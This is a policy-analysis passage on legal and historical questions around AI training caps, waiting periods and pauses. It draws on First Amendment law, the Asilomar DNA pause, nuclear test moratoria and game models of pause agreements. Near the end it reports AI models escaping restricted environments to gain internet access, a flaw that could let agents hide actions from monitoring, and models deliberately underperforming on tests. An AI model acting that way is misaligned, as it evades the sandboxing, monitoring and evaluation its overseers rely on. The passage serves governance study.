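A finished AI model can help its developer build a better one, which is why Amodei and the AI Futures Project proposed waiting periods only for using a model this way. When Camarillo regulated the timing of Pardee's housing, it did not have to consider whether a finished house would help Pardee design the next one.

A required wait before a company may use a new model in capability research is a timing rule for any particular model, because the date the wait ends is known. But suppose the wait is nine months and the company finishes a better model every six. By the time it may use a model in capability research, it already has a better one. If x is "use our best model for capability research", then T(x), the earliest lawful date for x, is infinite. The rule permanently limits the company's researchers to older models than the best one it may sell. Anthropic's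 14-day wait would have this effect only if the company finished a better model at least every two weeks.

A waiting period becomes more like a content rule as AI speeds up software development, and nobody can classify it as a rule about timing or content without knowing how often new models appear.

Models that do research could also raise g. If the requirement fell threefold in the first year, ninefold in the second and 81-fold in the third, the 4.2-year delay would end after about 2.3 years. Barnett points out that limits on human researchers would do much less to prevent this, because the model could find the better methods itself. However, a University of Chicago team reported in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the largest past algorithmic advances needed a great deal of computing to develop and test. If that remains true, a cap would slow both models and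 human researchers.

### Out of date on release

Justice Mosk argued in the Camarillo case that a long delay changes what a builder gets, partly because labor and materials cost more every year. For an AI company, the cost mostly falls with time. If the computing needed to produce a given ability falls threefold each year, a company that waits two years needs only a ninth as much.

Delaying a model's release removes the advantage of having its abilities early. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year on a scale where OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5 are about 1.05 units apart. A model released two years late would therefore be roughly as far behind as GPT-4 was behind GPT-5, and few customers would want it.

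But that happens only if other developers keep going. If the cap binds every developer, they all fall behind the old trend together, and the company that waited may still have one of the best models. If it binds developers in only one state or country, their permission to train may have almost no value by the time they can use it. A faster builder in the next town would not have made Pardee's houses obsolete. Whether a rule covers everyone in the same position, one of the four questions drawn from the Camarillo case, therefore matters more for models than for houses.

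The wording of a promise also matters more for software. If a state promises that a company may carry out a training run of 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the company can still do that run after a two-year delay. If the state promises that the company may train frontier models, the same delay causes a permanent loss, because the frontier moves and the company can't recover the two years it would have spent there. Mosk's argument is therefore strong for a promise about frontier models but weak for one about a run of a stated size.

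### A power that can expire

Camarillo could have repealed its quota in 1985 and adopted it again in 1990. Builders would have put up some houses in between, but the city would have kept its power over any not yet built. A government that allows the release of a dangerous model may not be able to restrict it later.

A trained model is made up of numbers called *weights*, and anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model. Barnett notes that the weights of leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training such a model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run it. Deleting the weights is not a remedy, because training spreads copies over many machines and nobody knows how to prove to a suspicious rival that every copy is gone. Once the weights are public, a statute can still forbid people to use the model, but in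 practice they can start using it immediately.

Scher and colleagues accept this for models that already exist. By mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 above their 10²⁴ ceiling, and developers had published the weights of many of them.

A government could also lose its power to delay even if no model is released. Chips might spread to places that inspectors can't find, or developers might learn to train large models across many small clusters. If algorithms improved enough, one home graphics card might be sufficient. Barnett thinks some problems, such as a country's refusal to accept inspections, could be reversed, but that continued algorithmic progress and the release of a dangerous model would be almost impossible to undo. Since nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, he wants governments to prepare early by tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated and developing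 ways to monitor data centers, none of which would itself halt AI development.

The argument is convincing about model weights, which are easy to copy. It is less useful for deciding when to act, because someone could say in any year that the last chance may be about to pass.

Leicht is uncertain about much the same things but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He thinks people do not yet know enough about the form advanced AI will take to regulate it comprehensively, and that a mistaken law could become a lasting barrier. The two disagree less about the next step, because Leicht also supports reporting requirements, outside testing and whistleblower protection, which a government can adopt without deciding what it will eventually limit.

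### Would a moving cap solve the problem?

A legislature might try to restore a true timing rule by changing the cap every year, for example with a phased cap that rises on a published schedule. If the cap starts at 10²⁴ FLOP and doubles every year, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP becomes lawful after 6.6 years. An ability that initially requires 10²⁶ FLOP arrives sooner, because the compute it requires falls while the cap rises. Its delay in years is ln(C/K) / (ln(g) + ln(h)), where C is the compute it initially requires, K is the starting cap, and g and h are the yearly factors by which the requirement falls and the cap grows.

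The other design is an indexed cap, which the government adjusts for algorithmic progress. Suppose the goal is for capability to advance only as fast as it would if developers kept today's methods and doubled their computing every year. If g is 3, the government has to lower the cap by a third every year, since 2/3 × 3 = 2. To stop capability from advancing, it would have to lower the cap by two thirds every year.

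The table starts each cap at 10²⁴ FLOP. The last three columns give the wait for an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today.

| Cap | Wait for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP | Wait for the ability if g = 1.5 | If g = 3 | If g = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Never lawful | 11.4 years | 4.2 years | 1.7 years |
| Doubles every year | 6.6 years | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| Falls by a third every year | Never lawful | Never lawful | 6.6 years | 1.9 years |
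| Falls by two thirds every year | Never lawful | Never lawful | Never lawful | 2.8 years |

The phased cap restores a timing rule, because the run and the ability each have a date whatever the value of g. However, the legislature can't control when the ability arrives.

The indexed cap gives the government that control only if its estimate of g is correct. Suppose it assumes g is 3 and plans a delay of 6.6 years. If g is actually 1.5, the low end of the interval around the threefold estimate, the cap becomes an unintended ban. If g is 16, the delay is less than two years.

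Officials could correct the index as they learned more, but they would need good measurements. Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test whether their method could detect a sudden doubling in the speed of progress. Under moderate noise, it detected the doubling within two or three months. But it also falsely detected an acceleration 38 percent of the time on average in simulations that had none.

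Leicht expects trouble with any rule that takes effect when a measurement reaches some value. Companies can't plan around a vague trigger, such as the opinion of an expert panel, but they can manipulate a precise one, for instance by making a model do badly on the test. An index that depended on a panel's judgment would be close to a conditional rule.

A falling cap also outlaws some training runs that were lawful the year before. A company that had bought chips for one of those runs would have a complaint that Pardee did not, because Camarillo's quota removed no homes from the master plan.

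An expiry date is simpler because everything the cap restricts becomes lawful by that date, whatever g is. But the ability that a restricted run would produce may still arrive earlier. In the invented data-center case, the cap was 10²⁶ FLOP for two years, and the company planned a run of 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It would have to wait the full two years for that run, but by the formula a smaller, lawful run could produce the same ability after about 14 months at the threefold rate, or less than four months at the sixtyfold rate. A government that wanted two full years without that ability would have to restrict more than the size of the run.

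## Does free-speech law treat a cap on AI training as a limit on conduct or on expression?

A government that restricts more than the size of a training run may also restrict what researchers publish or what output a model gives its users. The First Amendment, which forbids American governments to abridge the freedom of speech, could then be an obstacle that Camarillo never faced. An AI company can claim that a system that produces text is speech, which Pardee could hardly claim about its houses. If a court agrees with the company, the government will have to justify a delay much more fully than Petaluma did.

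### Two meanings of "content"

American courts distinguish between *content-based* and *content-neutral* restrictions on speech. A content-based law restricts speech because of its topic or message. Courts apply strict scrutiny to such a law, upholding it only if it is narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest, and few laws pass this test. A content-neutral law regulates the time, place or manner of speech, regardless of what is said. Courts apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires the law to be substantially related to an important government interest and to leave people other ways to communicate.

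In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) give the example that a law against showing cannabis in public service announcements is content-based, while a law against televising any public service announcement after 10 p.m. is content-neutral.

The milder test does not require the government to choose the least restrictive method. In *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), the Supreme Court let New York City require bands at a Central Park bandshell to use the city's sound equipment and technician. The milder test applied because the city wanted to control the volume of the music, not its content.

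In free-speech law, "content" means the message, while a content rule for housing or AI usually has nothing to do with a message. Even a permanent ban on training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP is content-neutral in this sense, because it applies equally to a model that will write poetry and one that will write propaganda. A law that made chatbots wait three days before answering questions about a new tax bill would be both a timing rule and content-based.

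Many laws face neither test because they regulate conduct. In *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), a case about burning a draft card, the Supreme Court rejected the view that any conduct counts as speech if the person means to express an idea by it. If training a model is only conduct, the government needs little more than a rational purpose, which is all the judges required of Petaluma. An AI company challenging a cap therefore has to show first that the cap restricts speech.

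### Code that people read and code that machines run

The nearest precedents are about computer code. Krause (2026) reviewed three of them for the Third Circuit Court of Appeals in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*.

In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a professor wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, but export rules required him to get a license first. Two of the three Ninth Circuit judges held that his source code, the version of a program that people can read, was expressive because cryptographers used it to state hypotheses precisely and to review one another's work. The dissenting judge considered encryption code a tool whose ultimate purpose was to encrypt messages. The decision is not binding because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (Hug, 1999) to rehear the case, and the rehearing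 never took place.

Another professor challenged the same rules in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), and the Sixth Circuit went further by holding that the First Amendment protects source code in general. It compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. The court then applied intermediate scrutiny to account for what code does, and sent the case back without deciding whether the rules could stand.

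In *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001), the defendant had posted a program online that decrypted DVDs. The Second Circuit reasoned that code can be speech when one programmer sends it to another, but that a programmer's instructions to a computer never are. The defendant still lost because the statute applied to his code only for its ability to decrypt DVDs, which the court held was not speech.

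The Third Circuit case involved files for printing a plastic pistol with no serial number. New Jersey had made it a crime to distribute such files to people in the state who were not licensed gun manufacturers. The publisher argued that all code is speech. Krause answered that robbing a bank can be an effective way to teach bank robbery, but nobody has a First Amendment right to do it. She held that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code, and that anyone who claims protection must show that the restricted use of the code communicates ideas. The publisher lost because its complaint did not explain how people used its files.

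The Supreme Court may yet change this. Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the justices to resolve what it calls a split among the appeals courts over when the First Amendment covers code. New Jersey filed its opposition on November 25, according to the Court's docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026). By early December the justices had not said whether they would hear the case.

### Algorithms, weights and outputs

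No court has decided whether training a model is speech. Mark and Scher, whose paper is the most detailed attempt to predict the answer, divide the problem into parts. (Scher also helped to draft MIRI's proposed agreement, so he has an interest in finding such limits lawful.)

Some commentators think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because people write them in readable languages such as Python, discuss them and teach them in graduate courses. They think it probably doesn't protect a model's weights, because nobody discusses those trillions of numbers one by one and they serve as instructions to a machine.

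Mark and Scher compare weights to *object code*, the version of a program that a computer runs. They write that the Ninth Circuit denied object code protection in *Bernstein*, but the judges expressed no opinion on it, as Krause notes, and the *Corley* court presumed that object code can be speech between programmers. Whether weights are protected as speech is therefore a more open question than Mark and Scher suggest. Under the Third Circuit's approach, a scientist who sends weights to a colleague to study would have a better claim to protection than a company that loads them onto a server to answer customers.

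People disagree more about whether free-speech law protects a model's outputs. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect them as the speech of the person using the model, but not as the model's own speech. In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) argues for much broader protection on two grounds. The first is the public's right to receive information, which does not depend on who produced it. In 1965, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans return a postcard before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The second is editorial control, since a company chooses its training data and decides how the model should behave, much as a newspaper editor chooses what to print.

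The few recent rulings are less favorable to free-speech claims. A mother sued the chatbot company Character.AI after her son killed himself, and in 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined the defendants' request to dismiss the suit on free-speech grounds. The judge wrote that they had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech." The parties settled, so no appeals court reviewed that statement.

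In *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, Davila (2026) refused in August to block California's limits on personalized social media feeds for minors, because the companies had not shown that the feeds expressed a message or reflected human editorial judgment. EPIC, which had filed a brief in the case, distinguished removing hate speech, which is expressive, from maximizing engagement regardless of content. AEI objected that the ruling lets California make it harder for minors to receive speech that the First Amendment fully protects. An AI company could argue that it shapes a chatbot's answers far more deliberately than a social media company shapes a feed that predicts what people will click on. That seems right about the training that teaches a chatbot how to behave and when to refuse requests, but less so about the enormous computation that comes before it, which is mostly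 what a cap restricts.

### What each limit turns on

A cap on AI training limits how much computation a training run may use, regardless of message or function. Researchers can still publish any code they like. A court could reasonably treat the cap as a limit on conduct, like a limit on how much electricity a factory may use.

If a court did treat training as speech, the cap would probably face intermediate scrutiny. The government's purpose should be important enough, since Mark and Scher note that courts have accepted highway safety and energy conservation. The fit between the cap and the danger is easier to attack. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that no research has found models above 10²⁶ FLOP to be particularly likely to be catastrophic. OpenAI's o1-mini almost certainly fell below that line in 2024, yet it outperformed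 many frontier models at coding. The cap would probably survive anyway, because the fit doesn't have to be perfect, companies could still offer smaller models, and everyone would remain free to write and read what they liked.

Barthold's argument suggests the objection that a cap on AI training would limit what the public can read, because people can't get answers from a model that nobody may train. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that held a bookseller responsible for the contents of every book in his shop, because he would have stocked fewer books and the public would have had less to read.

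The Court has also protected the materials that publishers use. In 1983 it struck down a Minnesota tax on paper and ink that singled out the press and fell mostly on a few large newspapers. A cap that applied only to language models, and in practice to five companies, would be open to a similar challenge. A cap on every large training run, including those for weather forecasting and biology, would be easier to defend.

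A neutral cap could also fail because of the motive behind it. In March 2026, Judge Rita Lin found strong evidence that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, which she called "classic First Amendment retaliation," according to Reason's *Government Actions Against Anthropic Are 'Classic First Amendment Retaliation'* (2026). GigaLaw's *Judge Says U.S. Ban Violated Anthropic's First Amendment Rights* reports that she later ruled that the administration had violated the company's rights by blacklisting it as a supply-chain risk. A company can win a retaliation case without proving that its models are speech. If a legislature set a cap just below one outspoken company's planned training run, that company could make a similar claim.

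A waiting period before a company may use a new model in capability research restricts what the model is used for. The company could still publish its findings and hold any opinion about them, but it could not use the model for that research for 14 or 90 days. A wait before public release is legally riskier for the government, because it keeps the model's answers from people who want to read them. But if the wait is short and the same for every model, it looks like an ordinary time restriction, and the public can use older models in the meantime.

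Whether a capability threshold limits conduct or expression depends on the test used to measure it. Evaluators measure a function when they check whether a model can break into a computer, but they judge what it says when they check whether it will explain how to make a biological weapon. Mark and Scher concede that weapon instructions are speech, so a court might apply strict scrutiny to the second kind of test. They think the government could still win. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching designated terrorist groups peaceful ways to resolve conflicts, without requiring proof that the groups planned an imminent attack. But Mark and Scher warn that some judges may find the danger of losing control of AI too abstract.

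Critics could add that a safety requirement may change what a model says on other subjects. In one experiment that Mark and Scher cite, researchers trained models to write insecure code, and some became malicious and deceptive in conversations unrelated to code. A company that retrained its model to pass a government test might therefore unintentionally change the model's answers to political questions.

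A threshold on loss, like the one Pachocki suggested, avoids much of this trouble because it does not depend on what the text is about.

The AI Futures Project's requirement that companies publish their safety research raises a different problem, because the First Amendment also restricts laws that force people to speak. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) warn in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that state laws requiring AI companies to disclose information may violate the amendment.

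### When the wait is itself the violation

Landowners around Lake Tahoe were not automatically entitled to compensation when they lost the use of their land for 32 months. Courts are much less tolerant of government delays to speech. A *prior restraint* is an order or licensing rule that blocks speech before it occurs, and courts presume that most prior restraints are unconstitutional.

In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a Baltimore theater owner showed a film without first submitting it to the state's board of censors. Maryland admitted that the board would have approved the film, but convicted him anyway. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction. It held that a state could require theaters to submit films in advance, but that Maryland's procedure put the burden on the theater owner and did not guarantee a prompt court decision. An owner entitled to show a film might have had to wait so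 long that the right had little value.

Mark and Scher list the safeguards that a licensing system for speech now needs: clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal.

The supervised training runs in MIRI's draft would do badly on this list. The agency may extend its 30-day review as often as it likes and may pause a run over "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors," a phrase the article does not define. A government can appeal against excessive delay only to the agency's own director or council. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Federal appeals court strikes down encryption policy* reported that Judge Betty Fletcher, in *Bernstein*, condemned export rules that let officials "restrain speech indefinitely with no clear criteria for review," a description that fits the draft quite well.

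The draft may not need all these safeguards. If training is conduct, *Freedman* does not apply. If it is speech, the draft could still rely on *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), in which the Supreme Court held that a content-neutral permit system for large park events did not need the full *Freedman* procedure but did need standards clear enough for a court to enforce. A review that only checked the size of a training run would probably pass, but one that let officials stop a run because its behavior worried them might not.

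Signing a treaty would not free the United States government from the First Amendment. But Congress could fix much of the procedure in the statute implementing the treaty, by setting a final deadline and letting developers go to an American court. The FRONTIER Act's short suspensions, which need new evidence for each renewal, are already closer to what *Freedman* requires.

### Secret research

The riskiest part of MIRI's draft is its ban on some AI research, because the ban covers publishing and teaching and so restricts what people say about a subject that officials choose.

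Mark and Scher consider a related proposal for the government to classify dangerous AI research as it does nuclear secrets. An order not to publish such research would be a prior restraint of the most suspect kind. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop *The New York Times* from publishing a secret Defense Department study. Under the standard Mark and Scher take from that case, the government must show that publication will surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the nation or its people.

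Courts have rarely found that publishing information would do enough harm to justify blocking it. In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin stopped *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article that supposedly explained how to build a hydrogen bomb. Another newspaper then printed similar information and the government dropped the case, so no higher court reviewed the order. The destructive power of hydrogen bombs was already known, whereas Mark and Scher wrote in 2025 that AI had not yet demonstrated comparable destruction. They thought corporate research might receive less free-speech protection than academic research, but that both would probably receive some.

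American courts could therefore uphold MIRI's cap but strike down its research ban, which would leave better algorithms free to weaken the cap.

### A right to compute

State law may give a company a better argument than the First Amendment. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 protects people's ability to own and use computing resources for lawful purposes, and describes limits on that ability as infringing the rights to property and free expression. Any restriction must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. This test is close to strict scrutiny, but a company can invoke it without first proving that training is speech.

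A flat FLOP cap would be hard to defend. Preventing a catastrophe is surely a compelling interest, but the state would have to explain why it stopped every large run instead of testing each model and stopping the dangerous ones. A cap with an expiry date would be easier to defend than a permanent one, particularly if the state could show that no reliable tests existed yet. The state might also argue that a run above the cap is no longer a "lawful purpose." A judge should be wary of that reading, because it would exempt any new restriction from the act.

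The act is a weaker limit on the legislature that passed it, which could adopt a cap and exempt it from the act in the same bill. Cities, counties and state agencies cannot exempt themselves and would have to meet the test. The act does not limit Congress. A legislature would find it harder to avoid a right to compute in the state's constitution, which it could not repeal by an ordinary vote. No court appears to have decided how such a right applies to AI training.

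## How do temporary limits on a technology end?

A temporary cap is easier to defend in court than a permanent one, but people have to believe it will expire. Planners around Lake Tahoe imposed two consecutive building moratoriums that lasted 32 months in total, and Camarillo's council extended its housing quota for ten years when it was due to end. Temporary limits on more dangerous technologies also have a mixed record.

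### Seven months without certain experiments

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and called the result recombinant DNA. Some worried that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumor virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In July 1974 a National Academy of Sciences committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One kind would have given bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other would have put DNA from animal viruses into a form that bacteria could copy.

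The letter asked scientists to wait until somebody had better evaluated the hazards or developed good ways to stop the altered DNA from spreading. Either event would end the pause. The committee also asked for an international meeting early the next year, so there was a planned time to discuss ending it.

About 150 people, most of them biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast. They still did not know how dangerous the experiments were, so they relied on the second condition to end the pause. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside them. A few experiments, such as those with DNA from highly dangerous microbes, would remain on hold.

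The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, turned these recommendations into rules for its grant recipients in 1976. It began to relax them in 1978, as experience suggested that the risks were smaller than people had feared.

In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed a three-month moratorium on the riskier recombinant DNA experiments, which Harvard wanted to do, and later extended it. A panel of residents studied the question, and in February 1977 the council let the work go ahead with some extra safety rules.

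The Asilomar pause ended quickly partly because the people who wanted to do the experiments also decided when they were safe to do. They had a strong reason to develop safeguards, but also a reason to accept weak ones. The risks turned out to be small, so nobody learned how well the arrangement would have worked if they had been large.

### Thirty-four months without nuclear tests

In 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a test-ban treaty. President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from the start of the talks on October 31, and to renew the suspension each year if inspections and arms control made enough progress. The Soviet Union tested twice more in the first days of November and then stopped.

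The negotiators could not agree on inspections. At the end of 1959, Eisenhower said that the United States was free to resume nuclear testing but would announce it first. From then on, the moratorium had no end date or condition, and it lasted only as long as each government preferred it to testing. France, which had never joined, tested its first nuclear bomb in February 1960.

The Soviet Union announced at the end of August 1961 that it would resume nuclear testing, and it exploded a bomb on September 1. It carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest explosion anyone has ever set off. A series of that size takes a long time to organize, so the Soviet government must have been preparing while the moratorium was still in force. The United States resumed underground tests two weeks after the first Soviet test, and tests in the atmosphere the following spring.

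In August 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them from a distance. It allowed tests underground, where the three governments had never agreed on inspections. The treaty had no end date, so a temporary halt to all testing had given way to a permanent rule about where to test. Fallout fell greatly, but the countries continued to use underground tests to develop new weapons for decades.

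### A funding pause that came back

*Gain-of-function* research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. The controversial kind makes dangerous viruses deadlier or more contagious, usually to learn how they might cause a pandemic. In 2011 the public learned that two teams had altered bird flu so it could spread through the air between ferrets. After several accidents at federal laboratories, the U.S. government announced in October 2014 a pause in new funding for work expected to make the influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more contagious.

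The pause was to last until the government adopted a new policy. Only officials could meet this condition, and they could do so at any time. The pause lasted 38 months, during which the NIH let some of the affected projects continue. In December 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a framework under which a panel would review the riskiest proposals one by one, and the NIH lifted the pause.

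In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until his science office wrote a stricter policy, which was due within 120 days. The office missed the September deadline. This second pause, which like the first was to last until a new policy was written, could have stopped a scientist who had already waited out the first.

### A timetable for a ban

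The Montreal Protocol of 1987 also used dates, but to tighten limits rather than end them. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The protocol first required richer countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 the parties agreed to eliminate them by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline forward to the start of 1996. Developing countries had until 2010. The parties allowed exemptions for essential uses such as asthma inhalers.

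Until the end of 1995, a company in a rich country could lawfully make CFCs at any time, so T(x), the earliest lawful date for x, was immediate. After that, T(x) was infinite unless an exemption applied. The Montreal Protocol is a content rule that takes effect on a schedule, like Germany's closing dates for reactors. The schedule gave manufacturers time to find substitutes, and once they had, governments could make the dates earlier at little cost.

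| Limit | Start | Condition for ending | Actual end | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA pause | July 1974 | Better knowledge of the hazards, or safeguards | February 1975 | Safeguards matched to risk, then NIH rules |
| Nuclear-test moratorium | November 1958 | At first, yearly renewal; none after 1959 | September 1961 | Two years of testing, then a permanent ban except underground |
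| Gain-of-function funding pause | October 2014 | A new government policy | December 2017 | Case-by-case review, then a second pause in May 2025 |
| Montreal Protocol, CFCs in rich countries | 1989, when it took effect | None, because it leads to a ban | Not meant to end | Substitutes, and later limits on some of those |

Four well-known cases can't show how often temporary limits become permanent, but they suggest that limits end better when something is ready to replace them. The biologists had safeguards to agree on, while the nuclear powers had no treaty in September 1961 and immediately resumed testing.

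### The AI companies' own pauses

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted research environments. In some cases they succeeded by finding previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed.

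This pause ended on October 1, when OpenAI resumed training with internet access blocked. A restriction on how it trains thus replaced the delay. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company announced the restart on October 23, too late for outsiders to use the announcement to object beforehand. On October 22, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had described weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

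Anthropic's six-week postponement of model training had not ended by early December. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that it would last until at least January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) includes Amodei's explanation that the company wanted better security for its model weights and better alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

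Eleven days and six weeks are short compared with 34 or 38 months. That may be enough time to repair known flaws in a network, but it is much less than the year or two that Amodei thinks could make a large difference to safety research in general. OpenAI decided for itself when to resume, as the biologists did at Asilomar and as Anthropic will.

### Writing the exit into an agreement

An agreement between governments would need terms for ending it that several of them accept. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for such terms in earlier treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defense, climate and the ozone layer. None named a goal that would end the whole treaty once the parties reached it. They mostly set out how a single country could leave.

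Countries' use of withdrawal clauses has caused trouble. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 under a clause about "extraordinary events." North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many other parties still do not accept that it left. Finke found that no country had withdrawn from the ozone agreements, which suggests that countries are more satisfied with them.

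He assumes an agreement much like MIRI's proposed cap on training runs, signed by China and the NATO countries. The parties would raise the cap in steps as they met *relaxation conditions*. He judges these conditions by four properties, in this order of importance:

1. **Accuracy.** The condition should be met when the danger has really fallen, even if companies are trying to meet it on paper.
2. **Preservation of sovereignty.** A government should keep a plausible way out if it changes its mind, because otherwise it may refuse to sign, or may cheat.
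3. **Verifiability.** Everyone should be able to tell whether the condition has been met.
4. **Precedent.** Governments trust conditions that have worked in earlier treaties.

No condition for ending a limit does well on all four criteria. A fixed time limit is easy to verify and has good precedents, but Finke rates its accuracy as low because the passage of time is not evidence of safety. Developers who expect the limit to lapse can also spend the last months preparing for a burst of training. A condition based on progress in safety research and society's readiness is the most accurate, but experts do not yet agree on what progress would be enough.

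A third option is to lift the cap after a period without AI accidents. This condition is easy to check, but harmless use of today's models would be weak evidence that much stronger ones are safe. Someone who wanted to keep the cap could also cause an accident on purpose.

He recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. These conditions would cover AI escaping human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

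The model for this is the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which countries promised to study the ozone layer and left limits to a later protocol. Because AI develops much faster, Finke proposes setting limits first and then researching when to lift them.

A country could also leave because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. He chose four months because that is roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data center, so the parties would have time to respond if a country outside the agreement began to build one. He would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up.

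When the parties disagree, the default may matter more than the wording of the condition. The cap is weak here because continuing it after five years takes an agreement, so a government that wants it to end can reject every proposed condition and extension. MIRI's draft has the opposite default. Its ceiling stays until officials change it, so a government that wants to keep it only has to prevent that change.

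### Why a pause may get harder to keep

Whether an agreement could last five years depends partly on how long governments want to keep it. The economist Li Gan has built two relevant models, whose results are calculated from the numbers he put in rather than observed.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) imagines that a leading country and a follower six months behind agree to pause for 36 months. If the follower secretly broke the agreement on the first day, it would need 12 months to reach the level where the leader paused. Most of its early progress would come from copying the leader, and copying gets slower as the gap closes.

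But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and in the model their computing power doubles every six months, so a follower that cheats later has more computing power to use. If it complied for 12 months before cheating, it would need only 8.6 months to catch up, and after 24 months only 5.7. The leader would have less time to react, even though the gap between the two countries' AI models had not changed.

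The country that might be cheated needs inspectors who will find the violation in time. Suppose they make m findings a month on average and the country has w months to respond. The chance that a cheater escapes is then e^(−mw). Gan gives each government a payoff of 2.5 if both cooperate, 3.2 if it cheats and escapes, and 1.0 if both race. A cheater who is caught ends up in the race, so cheating is worth 1.0 + 2.2e^(−mw) on average. It stops being attractive when

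m ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) / w ≈ 0.383 / w

Inspections reduce each country's payoff by 27m. A government will accept them only if 2.5 − 27m is at least 1.0, the value of racing, so m can be at most about 0.056. Inspections within that limit can prevent cheating only if w, the follower's catch-up time, is at least 6.9 months. It falls below that at month 18.9, and from then on cooperating with enough inspections to prevent cheating is worth less than racing.

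The date moves a great deal when the assumptions change:

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries also do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Inspections cost half as much | At least 31.8, where the model stops applying |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never supportable |
| The leader needs two months to restart its program | 10.9 |
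| Computing doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader's own cheating also gets faster as chips accumulate | 12.4 |
| The follower has as much computing as the leader | Never supportable |

With the cheaper inspections, cooperation does not fail at month 31.8, because the leader would restart on schedule at the end of the 36-month pause before a cheater could catch up. The calculation therefore no longer applies that late in the pause.

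The payoffs are illustrative, and Gan says there is no evidence to guide two of the main values behind them. When he replaces the game's catastrophe risks with the much higher ones in his own scenario, cooperation can be sustained only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, the leader would rather keep waiting than join such a dangerous race, so its threat to restart is not credible.

He also assumes that a country loses its strategic position as soon as a rival overtakes its frozen models. In his example, though, the leader restarts after the full 36 months and still reaches the final stage of AI development first. If only that final stage mattered, the follower would gain much less by cheating.

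The direction of the result is more convincing than the dates. A pause on training that lets chips pile up leaves both sides better prepared to break it, much as the Soviet Union could prepare its tests during the test moratorium. The same risk applies to the AI Futures Project's Plan A, which would have the United States and China pause for five years from 2035, and to Finke's five-year limit. In the model, catch-up time falls only because computing grows, so an agreement that froze the number and quality of chips would keep it from falling, though inspectors would have more to check.

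### Fixing the danger or fixing the date

The second model concerns a single AI developer. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan asks whether a regulator can promise both that the danger in any month will stay below a ceiling and that no advance will arrive more than 12 months late. The deadline represents how much of its lead a country can safely lose.

The developer divides its computing among customers, research on stronger models and safety research. The AI Futures Project judges that, without regulation, getting from AI that automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at almost everything takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The risk ceiling is about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies.

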